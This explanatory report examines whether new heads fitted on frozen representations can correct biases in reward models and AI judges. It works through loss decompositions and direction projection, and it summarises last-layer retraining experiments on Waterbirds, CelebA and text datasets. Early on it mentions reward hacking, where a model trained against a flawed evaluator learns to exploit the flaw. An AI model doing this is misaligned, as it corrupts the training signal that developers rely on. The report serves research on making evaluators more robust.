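# How far new heads on frozen representations can repair a flawed AI evaluator

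## How an AI evaluator turns a response into a score

An AI evaluator is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers rely on evaluators because human graders are slow and costly. The two common kinds are reward models and AI judges. A reward model is a language model with a small added part that gives each response one number. An AI judge is an ordinary language model prompted to say which of two responses is better, or what grade a response deserves, and it replies in words. Reward models supply the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning raw language models into assistants. Developers also use them in best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. AI judges are used to rank models against each other and label data for further training.

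Both kinds of evaluator make systematic mistakes, and a model trained against a flawed evaluator can learn to exploit the flaw, which researchers call reward hacking. Retraining a whole evaluator takes a lot of data and computing power. Refitting only its last step, the small function that turns the network's internal state into a score, takes very little of either. Whether this can fix a mistake depends on where in the evaluator the mistake arises.

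In a typical mistake, a reward model scored a false answer above a correct one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gave the model three answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer described the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition and scored 4.48. The second answer replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon, which made it false. It scored 4.47. The third and longest answer kept the false word, added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scored 4.66.

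*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) asks whether, in such cases, the model lacks the information needed for the right choice or has it but fails to use it in the output. The three scores are consistent with both explanations. The network may not separate the two physics terms at all, or it may separate them but give more weight to length in the final step. In the second case, changing a few thousand numbers might be enough to fix the error.

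### Reward models

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers, its activations, from which the next layer computes new vectors. Each vector is a representation of the text up to that token. Reward models usually use the last layer's vector at the last token, because these networks process text from left to right and only the last position draws on the whole prompt and response. This vector, written h, has 2,048 entries in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model.

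The head, the small final function on top of the network, turns h into a score. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, write the usual linear head as

r = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight for each entry of h. The head multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. Geometrically, w defines one direction in a 2,048-dimensional space, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it. Two responses can therefore differ greatly in directions perpendicular to w and still get the same score.

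People rarely supply absolute scores to train on. They supply pairs: one prompt, two responses, and a note of which one the annotator chose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard way to learn from such pairs, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(response 1 beats response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

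Training then lowers the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs. In the cat example, the correct answer scores 0.18 below the long wrong one, so σ gives it a 45.5% chance of being preferred, and the loss on this pair is 0.787. Equal scores would give a loss of log 2, or 0.693. If training put the correct answer two points ahead, its chance would rise to 88% and the loss would fall to 0.127.

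Only differences between scores matter here. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, so, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, the data do not determine where zero falls on the scale. For a linear head, the constant b cancels, and the difference between two scores is w·(h₁ − h₂). Fitting the head with the network frozen therefore amounts to logistic regression on differences between representations. If two responses have the same h, no choice of w can give them different scores.

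### Which parts get trained

Developers differ in how much of the network they adjust. *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural propriety, attaches a randomly initialized linear head to a language model and trains the head and the whole network together. This is full fine-tuning, which means further training that changes the network's weights and therefore h.

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. It keeps each original weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it, which still changes h. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, thin matrices of rank 8 hold about 33,000 numbers, compared with 4.2 million in the original. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) builds its reward model this way, replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a single linear layer and training that layer alongside the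 LoRA matrices.

In a low-compute example, *OR Else* keeps Llama-3.2-1B frozen, meaning its weights don't change, and trains only a head on top of it, using 8,000 preference pairs. The head is a two-layer network with about a million parameters, whereas a linear head on the same model would have 2,049.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on frozen activations, from any layer, to predict some property of the input. A linear probe for human preference can be mathematically identical to a linear reward head, but researchers fit the probe to find out what information a representation contains. A successful probe does not by itself show that the evaluator used that information.

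### AI judges

A judge needs only a prompt, with no added head. The RLHF textbook reprints one from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. It instructs the judge to compare two answers, explain briefly, and end with a marked letter, either A or B for the better answer or C for a tie. It also instructs the judge to ignore the answers' order and length, but those biases persist. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, also tried a simpler prompt that allows only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)", with no explanation.

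The network produces this verdict like any other next word. It multiplies the last layer's representation by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a number called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes how to get a continuous score from them. For a choice between A and B, with q(A) and q(B) the total probability of the tokens that spell each verdict, it is

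p(A) = q(A) / (q(A) + q(B))

Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.45, and other tokens the remaining 0.25. Counting only A and B, p(A) is 0.30/0.75, or 0.40. A user who sees only the printed letter gets one bit of this information and can't tell a 60–40 call for B from a 99–1 call.

Like a reward model, a judge uses a linear head if each of its verdicts is a single token. The logit of A minus the logit of B equals (u_A − u_B)·h, where u_A and u_B are the two tokens' rows in the vocabulary matrix. A reward model's weights w come from preference data, while the judge's weights come from general language training. In this report, "readout" means any step from representation to score or verdict.

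People obtain a verdict from a judge either by letting it write its answer and searching the text, or by comparing the logits of the verdict tokens at the first position, which takes far less computation. AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular leaderboard, computes its headline figure from the probabilities of a single output token. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared the two methods on five small open-weight judges, under a prompt asking for exactly one character. On a benchmark of hard technical questions, three of the judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Across 924 such pairs, the verdict reversed 89.7% of the time under the forced first-token reading when the two responses swapped places, against 47.5% for the written verdicts. Nearly every reversal came from picking whichever response was first.

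Accuracy barely changed, moving by less than a point in seven of ten conditions. The choice of method therefore mainly distorts audits of position bias, and part of a bias measured from first-token logits may be an artifact of the measurement. Even a judge that opens with a verdict reverses it in its later reasoning on up to 5.5% of pairs.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that when a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the written reasoning already settles the decision and the verdict token only repeats it. The probabilities at that token are therefore a poor measure of how close the decision was. When fitting a new head to such a judge, it matters which position in the text the head reads from.

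### Known biases and the tests for them

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a judgment bias as a systematic change in the evaluation when something irrelevant to the task changes but the quality of the responses does not. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve types of bias, five of which matter most here. The paper illustrates the types with the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger.

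An evaluator with length bias scores a wordy, false claim that 0.11 is the larger number above a brief correct answer. Confidence bias raises the false claim's score when it opens with "Undoubtedly", and format bias raises it when the claim is in bold type under a heading. Sycophancy, or agreement with the user, raises the score when the user has already expressed that belief. Position bias raises a response's score because of its place in the order.

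A reward model scores one response at a time, so it can't have position bias in quite this sense. But Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that current reward models' scores depend on the order of answer options inside a text. They also found length bias in both directions. Several recent models penalized long correct answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected.

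Four benchmarks recur in the research on repairs:

- LLMBar, by Zeng and colleagues, has 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other does not. In 319 of them, the adversarial set, the worse response tends to look better. One pair answers a question about what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The better response is a single sentence naming the independence referendum, and the worse one is a long paragraph about the region that never mentions the vote.
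- RM-Bench, the source of the cat example, presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. Its "hard" accuracy covers only the comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.
- RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them the evaluator must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The sixth, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and also checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.
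- JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), has 350 pairs of one correct and one subtly wrong response to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A single model wrote all the responses, which keeps the style similar. Judges see each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong.

### Where an error can enter

An evaluator's flaws can start with the human labels it learns from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 response pairs from a dataset used to train many leading open reward models. When only one response in a pair used structured formatting such as lists, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Some of that is probably a fair preference for readable answers, but a reward model can learn from it to score lists higher in general. A new head fitted to the same labels will learn the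 same preference, so it can help only if someone supplies better labels.

Labels don't fully explain why a reward model favors surface features, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of responses that differed mainly in one such feature. On these pairs, the features had a slight negative correlation with human choices (−0.12 on average) but a clear positive one with a reward model's choices (+0.36), so training had magnified their influence well beyond what people wanted.

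Another possibility is that the representation lacks the distinction. Zhou and colleagues describe a judge that may accept a fluent explanation of why the square root of 36 is 7. They call this a judgment error rather than a bias because the judge has failed to work out which response is right. JudgeBench rests on a similar idea, that a model that struggles to answer a question correctly will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If h is the same for both responses, no new head can separate them. The repair has to change h, through fine-tuning, LoRA, a stronger model, or more reasoning before the verdict. But a wrong verdict on a hard question doesn't prove that the distinction is missing, because "judgment error" describes the output and doesn't identify which part of the model failed.

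A new head can directly correct errors that arise when the representation encodes a distinction but the current head ignores it or gives more weight to something else. If h had only two entries, one for correctness and one for length, a short right answer might be (1, 0) and a long wrong one (0, 1). Weights of 1 and 1.2 would give them scores of 1 and 1.2, so the wrong answer would win. Setting the second weight to zero would reverse the result without changing the network. In real representations, length varies along a direction that mixes many entries and may overlap with the direction for quality, in which case removing the length direction also damages the information about quality.

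Finally, the score can be on the wrong scale. Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so a score of 4.48 means nothing by itself, and a developer who wants to discard low-quality responses has no natural cutoff. A judge can also rank responses well but grade them all too high. This is the easiest error to fix. Calibration, which adjusts scores after training to match observed frequencies or human grades, can correct it without a new head. But applying the same increasing function to every score preserves their order, so it can't make the correct cat answer win.

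Several of these errors can occur together, as they may in the cat example. The gap of 0.01 between "superposition" and "entanglement" could arise because h barely separates the two answers or because the head gives their difference almost no weight. The extra 0.19 points for the added clause look more like a reward for length. A new head might remove that reward and still leave the right and wrong answers almost tied.

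## What a new head on a fixed representation can change in theory

Whether a new head could fix an error like the one in the cat example depends on how much better other readers of the same material would do. A reader here is any function that predicts the right label from some input. Write L for the average loss on correctly labeled pairs:

- L_now is the loss of the present head on h.
- L_lin is the lowest loss that any linear head on h can reach.
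- L_h is the lowest loss of any function of h, however complicated.
- L_text is the lowest loss of any function of the prompt and responses themselves.

The evaluator's excess error is then a sum of three gaps:

L_now − L_text = (L_now − L_lin) + (L_lin − L_h) + (L_h − L_text)

These are the head gap, the form gap and the representation gap. None can be negative, because the present head is one of the linear heads, every linear head is a function of h, and every function of h is also a function of the text, since the network computes h from the text. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, used a similar sum to split up the errors of image classifiers built on pretrained networks. L_text need not be zero, since some pairs have no clear winner.

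Freezing the network fixes h, and with it L_lin, L_h and L_text. Refitting a linear head can at best lower L_now to L_lin, which closes the head gap and leaves the other two unchanged. A head with a hidden layer, like the one in *OR Else*, can go below L_lin and close part of the form gap, but no head can go below L_h.

The size of the head gap depends on the data. With h fixed, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in w, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal minimum. A reward head trained to convergence is therefore already the best linear head for its training pairs, and refitting it on them would change it little. The gap appears on pairs that break the patterns in the training data, such as pairs in which the longer answer is worse, and a new head needs to be trained on pairs like these. AI judges, whose final weights come from general language training, may have a large head gap even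 on ordinary pairs.

All of this assumes correct labels, and none of the three gaps includes label error. If annotators favor lists, even an ideal reader of the full text would learn that preference from their choices, and collecting more labels from the same annotators wouldn't correct it.

### Why "the information is present" says little

Two different responses almost never have exactly the same h. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that standard language models almost surely give different prompts different last-token representations.

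The proof treats the squared distance between the representations of two different prompts as a function of the network's weights. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Some weights separate the two prompts, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Randomly initialized weights therefore separate them with probability one, and gradient descent preserves this. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same representation. The result can fail in some cases, such as when values are rounded to a few bits or two tokens have identical embeddings.

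The representation gap is therefore zero for a reader with unlimited precision and computing power, which could reconstruct the text from h and then do whatever the best reader of the text does. But reconstruction can be very hard. The algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues provide needs the vectors at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise notes that the answer is unique but hard to compute. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to output distributions, so even a judge's next-token probabilities almost surely identify its whole prompt. By this standard, the reward model retains the difference between "superposition" and "entanglement", along with every other detail of the text, including typos.

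Capacity isn't the bottleneck either. A vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 32,768 bits, or about 1,931 tokens from Llama's vocabulary. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much of that kind of capacity a model can use. They froze the model and adjusted a single input vector until the model could reproduce a given text from it with at least 99% of tokens correct. This worked for texts of up to 512 tokens with Llama-3.2-1B and up to 1,568 with Llama-3.1-8B. Because they optimized each vector for one text, the results show how much a vector can hold but don't measure what is in an evaluator's h.

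A more useful quantity is what a limited reader can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define it relative to a set V of allowed readers. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average value of −log(probability given to the true label Y) that any reader in V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y) the lowest it achieves without seeing X. The usable information is the improvement:

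I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much X reveals about Y. For linear regression with a fixed noise level, it is the variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of that variance the regression explains.

Their main example is an intercepted encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, the encrypted text carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But an ordinary reader can learn almost nothing from it. Decryption adds no Shannon information, since no processing of data can, but it creates usable information. The layers of a neural network do something similar when they turn raw text into features that a simple head can use.

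When preference pairs are in random order, a predictor with no input can do no better than give each option a probability of 0.5, which yields a loss of 0.693 nats. The information usable by linear heads is 0.693 − L_lin, where L_lin is the loss of the best linear head. If L_lin is 0.50, the usable information is 0.193 nats, or 0.28 bits of the one bit in each label. The form gap is the information in the representation h that some predictor could use but no linear head can.

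This gap can account for all of the error. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can be rich in total information but poor in usable information. Suppose h is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for right answers and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for wrong ones. If all four are equally common, no linear head ranks a right answer above a wrong one more than half the time. A head that multiplies the two entries ranks every pair correctly, because the product is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones.

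A claim that an evaluator "knows" the right answer needs to specify what kind of model can extract that answer from its representation. For repairs that take little compute, that model is a linear head or a small network. Even with that model specified, a score on one dataset doesn't guarantee the same result on another. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a newer measure of the structure that a computationally limited observer can extract from data, and gives the same warning about it.

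### Removing a direction is a change of head

Some repairs don't refit the head at all. They find a direction in activation space along which a cue such as length varies, and remove it. If u is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the component of h along it is (u·h)u, and projection replaces h with h − (u·h)u. In matrix notation this is (I − P)h, where I leaves a vector unchanged and P = uuᵀ keeps only the part along u. Because P is symmetric, it can move from one side of the product to the other:

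w·(I − P)h = ((I − P)w)·h

Projecting the direction out of the representation therefore gives exactly the same scores as projecting it out of the head's weights. Fein and colleagues subtract directions from the final hidden state just before the reward head. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the head's weights instead, replacing w with w − αPw. The two methods find their directions differently, but the operation is the same. The identity also holds for several directions at once and for any strength α, where 1 removes the component completely and larger values reverse its sign.

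A projected evaluator is therefore still a linear head on the same h. Its loss can't go below L_lin, so any improvement must come from reducing the head gap. Given enough labels, a full refit would do at least as well on the pairs it was fitted for. Projection is simpler because it requires only an estimate of the cue's direction and leaves the other weights unchanged.

The identity fails for edits at earlier layers, because the layers in between are not linear. Suppose an earlier layer holds two numbers, a and b, and the next layer computes max(0, a − b), which the head multiplies by a weight. When a is 1 and b is 2, the result is 0, so the head outputs 0 whatever its weight. Removing b at the earlier layer changes the result to 1, so the head can output a nonzero value, which no new weight on the original result could produce. In real networks, attention can bring a removed feature back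 from other tokens, and normalization rescales whatever remains. Many models also normalize just before the head, so the identity applies only to the vector that the head multiplies.

Editing an earlier layer can therefore make changes that no new head can, including correcting errors in the form gap. But its effects are harder to predict, and only tests can show what else the edit changed.

### When quality and the cue overlap

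How much information about quality is lost along with a cue depends on the angle between their directions.

Suppose quality varies along a unit vector q and the cue along a unit vector c, and the cosine of the angle between them is ρ. Two responses differ in quality by an amount s, and the difference between their representations also contains random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. A head w turns the quality difference into a score difference of s(w·q), while the noise contributes σ|w|. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

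(s/σ) · (w·q)/|w|

The signal-to-noise ratio is highest, at s/σ, when w points along q. A head unaffected by the cue must satisfy w·c = 0, and the best such head is q − ρc, the part of q perpendicular to c. Its dot product with q is 1 − ρ² and its length is √(1 − ρ²), so its signal-to-noise ratio is √(1 − ρ²) times the maximum. Scaling up the weights doesn't help, because the noise grows with them.

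The blind head keeps 0.8 of the ratio at ρ = 0.6, about 0.2 at ρ = 0.98, and none at ρ = 1. With s equal to twice σ and normally distributed noise, the original head would rank 97.7% of pairs correctly if the cue never varied. The blind head would rank 94.5% correctly at ρ = 0.6, 65% at ρ = 0.98 and 50% at ρ = 1. Moderate overlap therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, and the loss grows steeply only as ρ approaches 1. Sycophancy may be a case of heavy overlap, since Fein and colleagues found agreement with the user entangled with useful signals.

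In eight reward models, Liu and colleagues compared the directions of various flaws with a general direction for style and found an average cosine of 0.40, ranging from 0.17 to 0.65 between models. If quality overlapped with style to the same degree, removing style would reduce the signal-to-noise ratio by between 1.5% and 24%. That is only a rough guide, because these cosines don't involve a direction for quality. Noise in real representations also differs between directions, so the relevant cosine is the one after rescaling the space to make the noise equal in all directions, and it can differ a lot from the raw cosine.

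Making the head fully blind to the cue isn't always best, either. Suppose the cue varies independently of quality, with standard deviation τ. A head that points straight along q picks up some of this variation as noise, but it is still more accurate than the blind head unless τ exceeds σ/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25σ at ρ = 0.6. Projection can therefore lower accuracy on ordinary data, where the cue varies little, and still help in best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, where optimization against the evaluator can push the cue far outside its usual range.

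### What ordinary training leaves for a new head

So far we have taken h as given, but training on misleading data also affects what h contains. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, worked out when such training leaves the core features, which determine the right label, in a form that a new last layer can use. They wanted to explain why Deep Feature Reweighting works, a method that refits the last layer of a classifier trained on misleading data.

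In their model, an input has a core part x₁ and a cue part x₂. The label depends on the core part plus some noise, and during training the cue depends on the label plus some noise:

y = x₁·β + ε_core and x₂ = yγ + ε_cue

Here β and γ are fixed vectors of length 1, and the two noise terms have standard deviations η_core and η_cue. At test time the cue is no longer correlated with the label, so x₂ is only noise. A two-layer linear network learns its features on the training data, and the researchers then refit its last layer on test data.

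During training, the core part and the cue are two imperfect guides to the same label, and the loss is lowest when the network uses both. The best share for the core part is

α = η_cue² / (η_core² + η_cue²)

α is 0.8 if the cue is twice as noisy as the core part, and 0.2 if the core part is twice as noisy as the cue. In the second case, a network that had learned only this one mixture would need last-layer weights five times as large to restore the full core signal, which would also amplify the useless cue.

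In the theorems, E* = η_core²/2 is the lowest possible test error. If η_core < η_cue, the error after refitting is at most (1 + η_core²/η_cue²)E*, plus a term that vanishes as training continues. When the cue is twice as noisy as the core part, this bound approaches 25% above the optimum. If η_core > η_cue, the error ends up at least 1 + kη_core²/(2η_cue²) times E*, where k is at most 1 and depends on the data and the learned weights. When the core part is twice as noisy as the cue and k = 1, the error is at least three times the optimum. When k is small, the guaranteed excess error is small too, so the theorem doesn't show that the error is large in every such case.

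Ordinary training preserves core features well enough for a new head to use if the label follows the core features more closely than the cue follows the label.

Ye and colleagues tested this on images, flipping some labels to control the noise. Their Dominoes dataset puts a photo of an object, the core feature, above a handwritten digit, the cue. They refitted the last layer on two versions of the same network, one from before and one from after training on the misleading data. Where the core noise was lower than the cue noise, that training improved the refitted accuracy by up to 6.7 points. As the core noise rose relative to the cue noise, the gain became a loss of up to 12 points.

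On Waterbirds, where the background is a cue to the type of bird, the cue noise was 5%. With no core noise, training raised worst-group accuracy, here the accuracy on whichever background the model handled worse, by 1.8 points. With 10% core noise, training lowered it by 5.5 points. Training was already harmful at 6% core noise, close to the point where, in theory, it switches from helping to hurting. On CelebA, a dataset of faces where gender is a cue to hair color, the gain shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 as core noise rose to 10%, but it never turned negative, even though the cue noise was only about 6%. The direction of the effect matches the theory in all three datasets, but the point where training starts to hurt doesn't match in all of them.

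The paper's remedy is to extract some features without using the labels, freeze them, and train the rest as usual. In the linear model, this reaches the optimal error for almost all noise levels. On Waterbirds with 10% core noise, it raised worst-group accuracy after refitting from 87.6% to 92.4%. With clean labels, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, at 94.5% against 95.0%.

For reward models, the result suggests that a new head on the original language model may sometimes beat one on the fine-tuned model, because noisy preference labels haven't reshaped the original's features. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured a 65.5% preference for structured formatting, which corresponds loosely to a cue with 34.5% noise. Training would then satisfy the condition as long as annotators pick the truly better response more than 65.5% of the time, which they may not do on subtle technical questions.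 This argument is only an extrapolation, and a long one, from a linear model and image classifiers to preference data.

Besides noise, it also matters how hard the core feature and the cue are to compute. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) varied this difficulty in artificial data where the core feature determines the label exactly, the most favorable case under the noise condition. The network learned the core feature more slowly when the cue was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. With unlimited fresh data it still learned the core feature eventually, even when the cue agreed with the label 99% of the time, but with limited data the delay led to worse results. The core feature and the cue ended up in largely separate groups of neurons. Retraining the last layer worked mainly by lowering the weights on the cue's group, which left the cue in the representation.

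### How many labels a head needs

The theorems in *Freeze then Train* assume unlimited data, but a real head is fitted to a limited number of pairs. A linear head on Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 weights that affect rankings. Given 2,000 pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent, some choice of weights fits every label, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the pairs used for fitting therefore doesn't show whether the head will rank new pairs correctly.

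The earlier example gives an idea of the cost. Leave the cue out and estimate the quality direction by averaging the difference vectors, preferred minus rejected, over N pairs. Averaging shrinks the noise in each direction to σ/√N, but with d directions the total error still has a length of about σ√(d/N). The fitted head then keeps this fraction of the ideal signal-to-noise ratio:

1 / √(1 + dσ²/(Ns²))

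For d = 2,048 and normally distributed noise, the expected accuracy on new pairs is as follows.

| Labeled pairs | Strong signal (s = 2σ) | Weak signal (s = 0.5σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 52% |
| 500 | 92% | 55% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 59% |
| 8,000 | 97% | 64% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 69% |

A few hundred pairs are enough when the signal is strong, but when it is weak, the head is still five points short of its limit after 8,000 pairs. The number of labels needed grows with 1/s², so overlap with a cue also raises it. At ρ = 0.98, the blind head keeps a fifth of the signal, so learning it equally well takes about 25 times as many labels.

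This also explains why projection can work with little data. A researcher can write pairs that differ in length or hedging and almost nothing else, which makes the signal for the cue very strong. Fein and colleagues built most of their probes from about 500 examples per dataset. Finding the direction of quality is harder, because responses that differ in quality usually differ in many other ways.

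Random labeling mistakes further increase the number of pairs needed. If annotators flip a fraction p of the labels at random, the average signal is multiplied by 1 − 2p, so a 20% error rate requires almost three times as many pairs. If annotators consistently prefer the cue, their labels add a multiple of c to the average, and the estimate converges to the wrong direction no matter how many pairs they label.

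Regularization, which penalizes large weights, reduces the number of labels needed. For linear regression with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information from N examples is at most a constant divided by √N. The constant depends on the lengths of the vectors rather than how many entries they have, so quadrupling the number of labels halves the bound for a network of any width.

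Dubois and colleagues studied 169 pretrained image networks and found that fitting the final classifier on limited data had become the largest source of error in recent models. This error can also change which representation performs better. With all the training labels, a linear classifier reached 76% accuracy on one network and 74% on another. With three labeled images per class, accuracy fell to 37% on the first network but only to 63% on the second.

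## Experiments that retrain the last layer of a misled classifier

Deep Feature Reweighting, the method that *Freeze then Train* set out to explain, surprised researchers in 2022 because it came close to the results of repairs that took much more computation. Much of the earlier work had traced a classifier's reliance on misleading cues to its representation. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photo of a car or truck. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so a network could use either half to predict the label. The trained networks used only the digit. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, but the outputs hardly changed when they shuffled the vehicles.

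This experiment measured only outputs, so the networks may still have encoded the truck in h. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this and found that misled networks often represent the right feature.

### How Waterbirds plants a cue

Their main dataset was Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, had built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds: an ocean or lake for water, a bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The label is "waterbird" for species such as gulls and pelicans, and "landbird" for the rest. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, which gives four groups of very different sizes:

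| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these images right but every image in the two small groups wrong. Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary network that classified every training image correctly. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in training, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%.

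### Taking the background away

Kirichenko and colleagues took ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on the 1.2 million labeled photos of ImageNet, and trained it on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. The last version contains no counterexamples. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

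| Training images | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without counterexamples misclassified most images in its worst group, but with the background removed, it recognized the same birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. The pattern was the same when the task was reversed, with the background as the label and the bird as the cue. A network trained without counterexamples then had a worst-group accuracy of 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. The effect therefore doesn't depend on any special preference for backgrounds.

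The network in the last row of the table was trained only on birds against grey, so it can't have learned to use the background as a cue. It also scored only 75.2% on ordinary images. Some of the errors on ordinary images may therefore come from unfamiliar background clutter rather than a learned shortcut.

Removing the background also changes the input, whereas a repaired classifier has to work on the full image. However, the network's score for a full image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the last layer mostly adds two separate contributions, new weights can shrink the background's contribution and keep the bird's.

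### Deep Feature Reweighting step by step

Deep Feature Reweighting, the method that Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, does this as follows:

1. Train the network in the usual way on the misleading data, without any information about groups.
2. Freeze the network, discard its head, and run held-out images through it. ResNet-50 turns each image into a vector of 2,048 numbers. Rescale each number to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the images.
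3. Balance the held-out set by keeping every image from the smallest group and drawing equally many from each of the others. For Waterbirds this leaves about 500 images.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the vectors, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

In the balanced set, the background no longer predicts the label, so putting weight on it doesn't help the new head classify the images. The penalty in step 4 matters because there are about four times as many weights as images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it.

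The researchers tried the method on two image datasets and two text datasets. In CelebA, a set of face images, gender is a cue to hair color, and blond men make up only 1% of the training images. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are a cue to contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic comments, and the cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

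| Dataset | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head | Average, old head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The gains were 18 and 41 points on images but only 9 and 15 on text. Average accuracy fell by up to 5 points, because the cue helps on the large groups and the new head loses that benefit.

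The old head's accuracy is a poor predictor of the new head's. One Waterbirds network, trained with different settings, scored 24.1% on its worst group with its old head and 88.0% with a new one. The researchers also removed the rare groups from the network's training data and used them only to train the new head. On CelebA, the new head raised worst-group accuracy from 21.7% to 89.0%. On CivilComments, the removal meant that every toxic comment in the network's training data mentioned a demographic group and no harmless comment did. The new head raised worst-group accuracy there from 8.4% to 66.5%.

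A new head also did better than fine-tuning the whole network on the same few labels. Fine-tuning the ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced held-out images, without the larger training set, reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, both about 4 points below the new head.

### How much came from pretraining

The networks may have had the core feature before they were trained on misleading data, so these results don't show that they learned it from that data. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a head to the ImageNet network before training the network on Waterbirds, and the head reached 88.7% on the worst group. When they trained a network on Waterbirds from random weights, a new head reached only 53.9%. Most of the information the new head uses on Waterbirds therefore comes from ImageNet, and the experiment mainly shows that training on a misleading dataset doesn't destroy it.

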